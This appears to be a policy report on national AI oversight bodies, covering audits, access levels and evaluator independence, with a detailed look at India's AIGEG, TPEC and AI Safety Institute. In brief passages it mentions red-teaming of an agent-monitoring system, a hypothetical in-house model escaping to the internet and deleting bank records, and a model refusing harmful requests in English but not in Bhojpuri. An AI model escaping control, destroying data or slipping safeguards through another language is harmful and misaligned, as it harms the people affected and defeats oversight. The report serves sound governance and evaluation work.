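# National bodies for AI oversight: coordination groups, technical safety institutes and expert committees

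## Three kinds of body and what auditing AI requires

National bodies for AI oversight are the organisations through which a government sets AI policy, tests AI systems and takes advice about them. Governments have mostly divided this work among a coordination body of ministers or senior officials, a technical institute that tests models, and an expert committee that advises, rather than giving it to a single AI regulator. They have largely left enforcement to the sector regulators that already police banking, telecoms, health and other fields.

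The companies that build AI systems still do most of the checking themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. Rules that bring in an outsider tend to come from financial supervisors and data-protection authorities rather than from AI law. For instance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

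### What each body does

| Body | What it decides | What it produces | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination body | Priorities, which ministry leads, where the government needs new rules | Strategies, guidelines, assignments to ministries | Test a model or, usually, penalise a company |
| Technical institute | What to test and how, within the access it has | Test results, testing methods, draft standards | Block a release or fine a developer, unless a statute lets it |
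| Expert committee | Only what to recommend | Opinions and warnings | Make anyone act, including the body it advises |
| Sector regulator | Whether a firm in its field has broken the rules | Licences, orders, penalties | Reach far outside its field |

India separates the three kinds of body most clearly. Its AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), created in April 2026, brings ministries together, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises it. An AI Safety Institute does the technical work. The division is less clear elsewhere. The EU's AI Office, for example, is part technical institute and part regulator because it both tests models and enforces the law on them.

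A technical body may have the expertise to draft a standard but little influence over the final version. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed to write a first draft of a standard for testing AI, but it expects to have no more say over the final text than any ordinary contributor to the international process.

A hypothetical case shows how work should pass between these bodies. A bank screens loan applications with a general-purpose model sold by a company called Corvane, and complaints reach the banking regulator. The regulator can demand the bank's records, but it has nobody who can test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), so it asks the technical institute. The institute reports that the model gives lower scores to applicants who write in a second language. The regulator then decides whether that breaks lending law and what the bank must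 do about it. If insurers and hospitals also use the model, the problem extends beyond the banking regulator's remit, and the coordination body has to decide who leads and whether the government needs a new rule. The expert committee can tell it whether the fault is specific to Corvane's model or common to models of this type.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar division for private bodies that would verify AI systems under licence. It describes test findings as "evidence, not verdicts" and leaves regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. Under its proposal, the people who write the rules would not run the tests, and the people who run the tests would not judge their own work. This separation creates hand-overs, any of which can fail.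 An institute may find a fault that no regulator has the power to correct, or the finding may never reach the right regulator.

### Where the technical institutes came from

Britain and the United States announced the first two technical institutes in early November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British institute grew out of a government taskforce set up earlier that year, and the American one began in the Commerce Department. Both have since changed their names. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May, and Canada and South Korea in November. Ten members, including Kenya and the EU, formed an international network that same month, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Institutes in the network have since tested models jointly.

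The institutes gave governments staff who could examine a model before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American tests of this kind found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside testing helps, but these developers chose to take part, so we can infer little from it about how the institutes would fare with an unwilling company.

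### Evaluation, audit, inspection and certification

Brundage and colleagues define "audit" more strictly than in common use, where it covers almost any outside look at an AI system. For them, an audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, by a qualified party, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standard. They define an evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Inspection and certification are separate activities. In an inspection, officials use legal powers to examine a company whether it agrees or not. In certification, an approved body attests that something meets a published standard.

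Suppose that Corvane has four secrets. With its safeguards off, Corvane-4 can write working attacks on banking software. Corvane's engineers use another version in-house that has wider permissions and that no outsider knows about. The company released Corvane-4 before its safety team had approved it, contrary to its published policy. A manager has deleted the log of an incident in which the in-house version got onto the open internet.

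A technical institute with a few weeks and a copy of the model without safeguards would probably find the attack capability, but one that tested only the public product might meet refusals and conclude that the model lacked the skill. Neither would learn of the in-house version. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of treating a sound result about the most visible system as a result about the whole company. They also warn of configuration drift. If Corvane gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter the week after the test, the result no longer describes the current product.

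An audit starts from criteria, here Corvane's release policy, and looks for evidence that the company kept to them. The missing sign-off would come out once auditors compared the policy with the release records or talked to the safety team. How much more they found would depend on the depth of the audit, for which Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels":

- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. Auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value.
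- AAL-2 takes months. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff, and can catch gaps between policy and practice, but a hidden system or deliberate concealment would probably escape them.
- AAL-3 lasts years and gives auditors authority to examine any part of the company. It should catch most concealment.
- AAL-4 aims to hold up even against a company that takes every chance to cheat.

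They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 around $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. So auditors today could find Corvane's sign-off failure, but probably not its secret model. An audit is also limited by its criteria. If Corvane's policy does not cover in-house use, auditors checking compliance with it will find nothing wrong there.

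Inspectors with the right powers could, unlike the auditors, arrive unannounced, copy the server backups and recover the deleted log, and refusing them would itself have legal consequences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries where on-site examination is already common. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act provides for evaluations by the AI Office and outside evaluators. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a body that would audit the AI Office's own methods and results. Inspectors would miss anything outside their legal remit. If they brought no technical staff, they would quite possibly miss the attack capability too, because they would not know how to look for it.

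A certifier would check Corvane against a standard and issue a certificate that customers could rely on. Certifiers have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006 of 2025, which sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for handling AI. A certifier would notice if Corvane had no written release procedure. But Corvane has one and ignored it, which a certifier who relied mainly on documents could easily miss. The certificate also would not show whether Corvane-4 can attack a bank.

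American states have begun to legislate on these activities, in different combinations. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit. California lets organisations earn a state designation as verifiers, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it does not require developers to use one.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). White-box access gives them all the internals, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs).

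The level of access determines which conclusions evaluators can safely draw. Safeguards on a released product can hide the upper limit of what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for a sound statistical conclusion. Seeing the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers, helps evaluators tell a refusal from a real inability. Usage is not settled, as the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* counts chain of thought as grey-box access, while AAL-1 includes it alongside black-box querying. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

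Complete access to the model would not have exposed Corvane's missing sign-off. For that, auditors need release decisions, incident reports, board minutes, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and staff who will talk to them. Some evidence, such as complaints and operating logs, is held by the organisations that use a model rather than by its developer, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects it. They cite Michigan, where the state unemployment agency depended on a private supplier for data about its own algorithmic system. The state's auditor general had the standing to request that data, but when he or she did so, the agency failed to supply it in credible, complete and timely form.

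Evaluators have had the deepest access so far when working inside the company. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues, who describe the exercise, call this an embedded assessment and want developers to give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to the idea, though companies can withdraw such commitments.

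### The AEF-1 conditions

An evaluator can see a great deal and still not be independent. AEF-1, a standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues (2025), sets out minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, which Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise as follows:

- Access: evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internals.
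- Resources: they have enough computing power to repeat tests and explore, and enough time to be thorough.
- Analytic autonomy: they, and not the developer, control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.
- Transparency: they are open about their methods.

If Corvane gives an institute five days, limits it to a fixed list of questions and keeps the right to edit its report, the evaluation fails on access, resources and autonomy, however good the institute's staff are.

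AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues think a prior question is missing: who controls the computers, data, money and model access that evaluators depend on, and can they take them away? In twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never got beyond partial independence. They concede that their definitions partly build in this result, and the sample is small, so I would not rely on the number. But the same concern applies to governments. An institute that tests by invitation could meet every AEF-1 condition this year and have no model to test next year.

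Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, rather than auditing by the state itself. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to match the pace of the industry, and that concentrating oversight in one institution is unwise. The obvious objection is that private auditors would depend on the companies they audit for money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same will happen if AI companies choose their own evaluators, and propose a compulsory common fund whose administrator would assign them. Many members of both groups work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain business from a private market, so their case against state auditing deserves some suspicion. The claim that governments struggle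 to hire and keep experts can at least be checked against the budgets and staff numbers of existing institutes.

### Reports, investigations and remedies

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though some laws define it differently. Suppose Corvane's in-house version reaches the internet again and this time deletes customer records at the bank. Some body has to receive the report, which requires a known address, a rule on who must report and how soon, and enough confidentiality that companies also report near misses. Finding out what happened is a separate task that requires the logs, the exact version of the model and people who understand both. Ordering Corvane to cut the model's permissions, or the bank to stop using it, requires legal power above all.

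A country can easily have one of these functions and lack the others. An incident database, for example, only receives reports. Investigation is difficult even with the company's consent. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 looking into an incident, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither organisation could have ordered OpenAI to change anything. The United States deliberately separates investigation from remedy in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the separation works because a second agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, has the power to issue binding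 orders.

### Questions to ask of each body

For any national body, seven questions bring out how much of this it can do:

- Does it have a basis in statute, or could the next government abolish it with a memo?
- Who chairs it, who are its members, and do AI companies have seats?
- How much money does it have, and how many technical staff?
- What can it see of a model and of the developer's records, and does it see them before release?
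- What can it do if a company refuses?
- May it publish its findings without permission from the company or a minister?
- When an incident happens, does it receive the report, investigate, order a remedy, or do none of these?

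## India: the ministers' coordination group and its expert committee

India's oversight bodies follow a plan that a government-appointed committee drew up in 2025. The committee, headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, delivered the *India AI Governance Guidelines* to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) on 5 November 2025 (Sharma, 2025, *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*). In April 2026 the ministry created the coordination group and the expert committee from that plan, but departed from it on who leads the group and who sits on it.

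### The design of November 2025

The drafting committee thought that existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks of AI. It wanted the regulators who already apply those laws to govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. But India has no general regulator for emerging technologies that could handle problems across sectors. An earlier government draft had proposed an inter-ministerial committee because departments and regulators were looking at AI separately. In *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the Internet Governance Project supported that idea in principle.

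The drafting committee called its version the AI Governance Group. It was to be a small, permanent body that could make decisions, with the Principal Scientific Adviser, the government's chief adviser on science, in the chair. It had five functions:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms answer for breaches of local law
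- oversee national initiatives on AI governance, public and private
- promote responsible innovation and beneficial uses of AI in key sectors
- study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws

A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise the group. The drafting committee wanted the TPEC to have a few members with experience in frontier research, engineering and data science, technology law, public administration and national security. They would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps, policy abroad and India's AI diplomacy. India's AI Safety Institute would supply both bodies with risk assessments.

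Existing ministries and regulators kept responsibility for enforcement. In finance, for example, the finance ministry and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, would apply the framework. Companies would start with voluntary commitments, some of which might later become mandatory. The drafting committee advised regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless they were necessary.

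### The group the ministry set up

In mid-February 2026, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, still listed both bodies as yet to be set up. On 13 April the IT ministry (MeitY) created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) by office memorandum, an administrative order. The order, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (MeitY, 2026), lists ten members. The drafting committee had described its own list as illustrative, so the ministry was free to depart from it.

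| Seat | Proposed, November 2025 | AIGEG, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Vice-chair | None | Minister of State for Electronics and IT |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Chair, with the adviser's office also a member | Ordinary member |
| IT ministry | Member | Its secretary, as member and convener |
| Department of Telecommunications | Member | Its secretary |
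| Department of Science and Technology | Member | Its secretary |
| NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | Member | Its chief executive |
| Ministry of Home Affairs | Member | No seat |
| Ministry of External Affairs | Member | No seat |
| Department of Economic Affairs | No seat | Its secretary |
| Chief Economic Adviser | No seat | Member |
| National Security Council Secretariat | No seat | One representative |
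| Telecoms, competition and data-protection regulators | Members | No seats |
| Banking and securities regulators, medical research council, university grants body | Suggested members | No seats |

The IT ministry now has three of the ten seats: the chair, the vice-chair and the convener. A scientific adviser would have been more neutral between ministries as chair, but a minister runs a department and can take proposals to the cabinet and bills to Parliament. The IT ministry also runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme to build and spread AI, so the group's chair is responsible for both promoting and overseeing the technology.

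The foreign ministry's absence is odd, because the AIGEG's tasks include developing India's position on AI governance and the TPEC is supposed to advise on diplomacy. The absence of the home ministry, which is responsible for internal security, matters less because the National Security Council Secretariat has a representative.

### Jobs, and the choice to deploy, pilot or defer

The word "economic" in the group's name comes from another document. In January 2026 the Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26*, the annual review of the economy, proposed an AI Economic Council. Its premise was that India has abundant labour and that unchecked automation would destabilise the country. The council was to set the pace of AI adoption, and the survey described it as "separate from the Governance Council". The ministry merged the two instead. Of the AIGEG's nine terms of reference, six follow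 the Guidelines almost word for word and the other three follow the survey:

- The group is to work with industry on a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment. It should cover which jobs AI will affect, where the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will automate work or merely assist workers.
- It is to assess the effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, taking account of informal work, differences in skill and differences between regions.
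- It is to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

The sorting depends on whether the data are available, whether people have the skills, whether the law is ready, and whether workers can adjust. The order gives no examples, so the ones here are hypothetical. An assistant that gives farmers advice in Marathi might have good data behind it and threaten few jobs, so the group could mark it "deploy". A tool that reads chest scans in district hospitals might be marked "pilot" if it works well but liability for missed tumours is unsettled. A system that would replace every clerk at a call centre in a town with few other employers might be marked "defer" even if it made no mistakes.

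This test assesses readiness rather than danger, so a surveillance system with plenty of data, trained operators, a legal basis and no effect on employment would pass. The survey had also called for strict limits on the misuse of surveillance, the monitoring of workers, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions, but the ministry did not include these limits in the AIGEG's terms.

The order also states no consequences for the labels, and nothing in it stops a ministry or a company from going ahead with a use that the group has deferred. Ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for applying AI after the India AI Impact Summit in February, according to remarks by the IT ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, reported in the August edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026) by Nadkarni. A published classification of even a few dozen of these suggestions would show whether the scheme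 can delay anything that a ministry wants.

The group has economists for this work but nobody from the ministries for labour, education or skills. That seems a more serious gap than the one at the foreign ministry, because the three ministries would have to carry out any plan to retrain workers without having helped to write it.

### What the group can make anyone do

The AIGEG has no power to audit a company, demand access to a model or impose a penalty. Its terms task it with issuing guidelines to ensure that firms are held accountable under local laws, but a company that ignored a guideline would face consequences only if a regulator or ministry with its own powers took up the matter. The group has no basis in statute. It exists because the IT minister approved a memorandum, which a later minister could rewrite or withdraw. The memorandum provides no budget or staff, sets no timetable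 for meetings and creates no duty to publish.

The AIGEG also has little power over other ministries. In ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), a retired senior civil servant argues that it cannot compel a reluctant ministry to change its training programmes or overturn a purchase that would eliminate jobs. The article also objects that the defence and education ministries, industry and academia have no permanent seats. It proposes a Supreme AI Council under the Prime Minister, with the AIGEG carrying out its decisions. The article wrongly puts the convener at joint-secretary level, when the order names the ministry's secretary, who ranks higher. This error does not affect the main argument, because a secretary in one ministry cannot give orders to another. A council under the Prime Minister would settle more disputes within government, but it would still need a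 law before it could demand anything of an AI company. It would also depend on the attention of a Prime Minister with many other duties.

The public record covers mainly the group's creation and what officials expected it to do. Two weeks after the order, unnamed officials described its plans in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). They expected the group to push for a single legal framework for every AI company operating in India. They also expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months, and to consult on which jobs were at risk.

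The later steps towards a law were statements by the minister and the ministry's secretary, not announced decisions of the AIGEG. The group may still have played a part, but because the minister chairs it and the secretary convenes it, outsiders have little way to tell its decisions from the ministry's. Published minutes would make the two easier to distinguish.

### The expert committee and its chair

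The ministry set up the TPEC on the same day as the AIGEG. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists six members, including the ministry's secretary, who chairs the committee. The two academics are Ravindran, who led the drafting of the Guidelines, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three members represent the industry bodies Nasscom (software and services), the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. The ministry copied the committee's tasks so closely from the Guidelines' proposal that the order still refers to the "AI Governance Group", a body that was never set up under that name.

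The official announcement, published in FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture* (2026), describes a standing body that gives the AIGEG usable advice on technical and policy questions. TPEC's membership covers fewer fields than the drafting committee wanted. It includes research, engineering and public administration, but no seat is reserved for a lawyer or a national security specialist, though an industry association could send a lawyer. Trade unions and civil society have no seats either, although the AIGEG has to plan for job losses.

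Half of the TPEC's seats belong to associations whose members will have to follow any resulting rules. Tech Observer describes the membership as a balance of academic expertise and industry perspective. That view has some merit, because the associations know how companies build their products and roughly what a rule would cost. But they also have an interest in which risks the committee treats as serious. The TPEC can only advise, so the associations cannot block a rule, but they can influence how the AIGEG first hears of a problem.

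The choice of chair is harder to defend. The secretary leads the committee that gives the advice, convenes the group that receives it, and runs the ministry whose policies it may criticise. Suppose the ministry has been promoting the lending model made by Corvane, the hypothetical company from the previous section, and the two academics conclude that the model is unfit for use. Their conclusion would reach the ministers through the official responsible for promoting the model. The drafting committee asked the ministry to set up the TPEC but did not say who should chair it, so the ministry could appoint an outsider without departing from the Guidelines. It could also let members publish their advice, including dissents, because the order does not forbid publication, though it does not provide for it either.

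### The regulators left out

The AIGEG has to coordinate policy across sector regulators, but none of them has a seat on it. Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, an April 2026 column for the privacy association IAPP, that this had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. Nadkarni named the telecoms, competition, data-protection, banking and securities regulators among the absent regulators.

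The damage depends on how else each regulator can bring issues to the group. If complaints about Corvane's lending model reached the RBI, the finance ministry's secretary for economic affairs could raise them. The telecoms regulator has a similar route through the Department of Telecommunications, and the Data Protection Board has one through the IT ministry. The Competition Commission comes under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, which is not a member. If Corvane tied its customers into exclusive contracts, the commission would have no obvious way to raise this with the group. Health also lacks an obvious route, because neither the health ministry nor the medical research council has a seat.

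An indirect route also loses information. The RBI's examiners may have seen exactly how a bank used the model and which applicants it turned down, while the secretary for economic affairs would have only a summary.

Although it has no seat, the RBI has meanwhile acted on AI risks. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, July 2026) describes a directive from early June that gave banks and other firms that the RBI supervises until 30 June to submit board-approved reports on gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. On 5 June the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, said that the RBI and a forum of regulators were both discussing "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On 24 June the RBI published draft guidance on how lenders should manage the risks of their models, including AI models bought from outside suppliers.

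The regulators can therefore act on AI, and at least some of them already meet elsewhere, which suggests they don't need the AIGEG to talk to one another. But the AIGEG will struggle to set a common approach if the regulators are working out their own in another forum.

The absence of the Data Protection Board has probably done little harm so far. In July 2026 Nadkarni still expected the board to start functioning within the following 12 to 18 months.

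There is a reasonable case for the ministry's choice. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* makes the official case that the group will coordinate faster and decide more clearly, while regulators keep their own roles. The Guidelines called for a small body but suggested at least fourteen institutions for it, and people tend to read prepared statements at meetings of that size. Keeping regulators off the group also protects them. The Competition Commission rules on cases against companies, and a seat under a minister who wants those companies to invest in India could expose it to pressure, or at least appear to.

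Leaving enforcement to the regulators is even easier to justify, because they have legal powers and know their industries. A new AI regulator would need years to learn banking or medicine. The RBI could set a deadline of a few weeks because banks cannot operate without its approval.

The criticism is therefore fair for competition and health, weaker for finance and telecoms, and weakest for data protection. The AIGEG could answer most of it by inviting regulators whenever their fields come up, which the order does not prevent.

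Even with a seat, the RBI would have no direct authority over Corvane, the model's developer, which is not a bank, an insurer or a phone company. The RBI can tell a bank to stop using the model, but it would not usually have reason to look at a model before a bank adopts it.

### From "no separate law" to a delayed consultation

A general AI law could apply to such a developer, and the Indian government has changed its position on passing one more than once. In April 2023 it told Parliament it was not considering an AI law. Around the same time, the IT ministry published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In March 2024 the government told companies to get its permission before deploying certain models, but it withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

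The 2025 drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate law "at this stage", given its assessment of the risks. It preferred targeted amendments, for example to copyright law and the rules that classify digital platforms, and listed new laws among its long-term options.

The platform rules are an example of the kind of gap it had in mind. Indian law shields "intermediaries", services that carry other people's content, from liability for that content if they meet certain conditions. It is unclear whether a chatbot, which composes its own answers, qualifies. When a member of Parliament asked during the July–August 2026 session, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does. An amendment could settle the question without a new law.

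But amendments have been slow. A government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. The second paper was still not ready in early October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

By then the government had moved towards a law, though as recently as December 2025 the ministry had preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible. In June the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said "there is a requirement for a new law", as exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* reported. He argued that the Information Technology Act dated from 2000, when the world was very different. Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would begin discussions with interested groups and start drafting. He credited the existing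 rules with handling early problems such as deepfakes, but saw a growing case for a separate law, according to Free Press Journal's *Time to think of dedicated law to regulate AI*.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. In *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), an agency report published by Prokerala, he named safety as the most important subject and also mentioned deepfakes and skills. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for a "techno-legal" solution, a term the Guidelines use for technical means of implementing policy, such as tools that authenticate content. He also expected industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, which suggests that the paper may keep much of the voluntary approach.

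Two weeks later, at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. He still expected the consultation to open within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The month ended in early November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry had attributed the delay to these developments, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The explanation makes some sense, because if the ministry misjudged the latest models, its paper would invite the wrong comments. But the models will keep improving while the ministry revises its text, and it could give the same explanation next spring. Since a consultation paper is not binding, the ministry could use it to ask what the new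 models require.

The scope of the law will remain unclear until the ministry publishes a text. The law might give the AIGEG a statutory basis, as Japan and South Korea have done for their coordination bodies, and it might give an Indian authority the right to examine a developer's models and records. It could also do neither and deal mainly with deepfakes.

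## India: the AI Safety Institute and the planned incident database

If India passes a law that lets an authority examine developers' models, the IndiaAI Safety Institute will be the obvious candidate for that role. So far it has been more like a university research programme than a laboratory that tests AI systems. India's national database of AI incidents is still mostly a plan, and CERT-In, a much older cybersecurity agency, has taken on part of the work.

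### The hub and its spokes

The IT ministry launched the institute in January 2025. The government had already consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international organisations about its scope and operating model, according to an answer given to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the resulting hub-and-spoke design. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are universities, research institutions and private companies that take up projects under the Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" heading.

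The Mission finds projects by inviting expressions of interest. The first call produced eight projects, LatestLY reported. IIT Jodhpur took on machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), IIT Roorkee took on synthetic data, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur took on bias reduction. IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a telecoms standards body, got a joint project on ethical certification, according to a list in Business Standard. The ministry had chosen all eight by December 2024, before it launched the institute, so they are weak evidence of what the institute would choose.

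This arrangement is cheap and draws on experts whom a government laboratory might struggle to hire. It suits slow research better than urgent testing, because a professor with students and a fixed project cannot easily set other work aside to test a newly released model, and a developer may hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen universities.

The institute could also face a conflict of interest. The Mission supports four start-ups that are building Indian foundation models, and 60% of that support is equity, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. If the institute tested one of those models, it would be judging a product in which its parent programme had a financial stake.

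### Money, staff and computing power

The Guidelines give no budget, headcount or computing allotment for the institute. The nearest official figure is for the whole Safe and Trusted AI heading, which gets ₹20.46 crore (204.6 million rupees, or about $2.4 million) of the Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission*. This is 0.2% of the total and about a fifth of what the Mission set aside for overheads and contingencies. The Mission's money has to last five years, according to Mint's *Big Chunk of India AI Mission Fund to Go Into AI Compute*.

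By October 2026 the Mission had 13 projects under this heading. If it split the full sum equally among them, with nothing for the hub, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, or less than $200,000. The five-year allocation would pay for about two audits at Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2 level, at around $1 million each. The comparison is rough, because Indian salaries are lower and the ministry may have added money since it gave these figures in 2024. But in February 2026 the press office's summary of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* still listed "adequate resources" for the institute as a recommendation.

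Computing power should be easier to find. By August 2025 the Mission was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI, at subsidised rates. It was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for strategic uses. The drafting committee recommended wider access to computing for safety tests but did not reserve a share for the institute.

### What the institute has produced

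The drafting committee suggested ten functions for the institute, in addition to a general task of testing AI systems. The table lists the main tasks alongside the publicly visible output.

| Task | Visible output by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Test and evaluate AI systems | No apparent evaluation of a named model |
| Draft standards, metrics and testing methods | A certification project with TEC; no apparent standard of the institute's own |
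| Promote safety tools | Research projects on bias, unlearning, synthetic data and algorithm auditing |
| Assess risks for the AIGEG and the TPEC | No apparent published assessment |
| Advise companies and regulators, including on how existing laws apply to AI | No apparent guidance note |
| Represent India in the international network | Not possible at the network's founding in November 2024, before the institute's launch |

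The institute has published nothing that a bank could consult to find out whether a model is safe to use in Hindi. It may be doing some of this work privately, for example by briefing ministers, and a new body needs time.

Other Indian bodies are further ahead on standards. TEC has issued a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. By the time of the Guidelines, the Bureau of Indian Standards had published 26 AI-related standards, all Indian editions of international ones, and was developing five more, including one on the quality of generative AI's output.

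There is no public sign that the institute has pre-deployment access to any frontier model. The Guidelines do not provide for such access, and the institute has no legal power to demand it. It would have to ask developers, most of them foreign, and would have a stronger case if it had already published good tests of publicly available models.

### The argument of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, twenty months after the launch, Hindustan Times' opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their answers. Three days later, the news agency PTI reported that experts were calling for India to write its own rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other risks, in an article published as Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact*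 (2026).

At India Mobile Congress in New Delhi, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, pointed to the 13 projects and said more would come after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). His wording leaves unclear whether the institute formally exists yet, although the ministry's secretary had written in November 2025 that the Mission "has instituted" it.

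Whatever the AI Safety Institute's formal status, the critics are right that India lacks a working institute, if "working" means testing models and publishing the results. The 13 projects are real work, but none of those the government has named is a benchmark, so they do not address Vatsa's criticism.

His complaint matters because foreign tests will miss some Indian problems. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request in English for instructions on mixing two dangerous pesticides, but answer the same request in Bhojpuri. A hiring tool might pass an American test for racial bias but mark down applicants whose surnames employers associate with a low caste. India could also produce a benchmark for such faults sooner than anything else, because researchers can run it on released models without a developer's cooperation or a new law.

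### Voluntary audits and CERT-In's guidelines

Until India has a body to test AI systems, the Guidelines rely largely on companies to check themselves. The drafting committee used "audit" to mean either a company's assessment of its own system or a third party's review, with the result disclosed as a certification mark. Only a third party's review would count as an audit under Brundage and colleagues' definition. Under "self-certification", despite the name, auditors or standards bodies would validate firms' results. The committee proposed to reward participating firms with official endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are trial schemes with some legal immunity.

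The rewards are weakest for the firms that most need checking. A lender whose model works well gains a certificate, while one that suspects a fault may gain only a written record of it, which a court could later ask to see.

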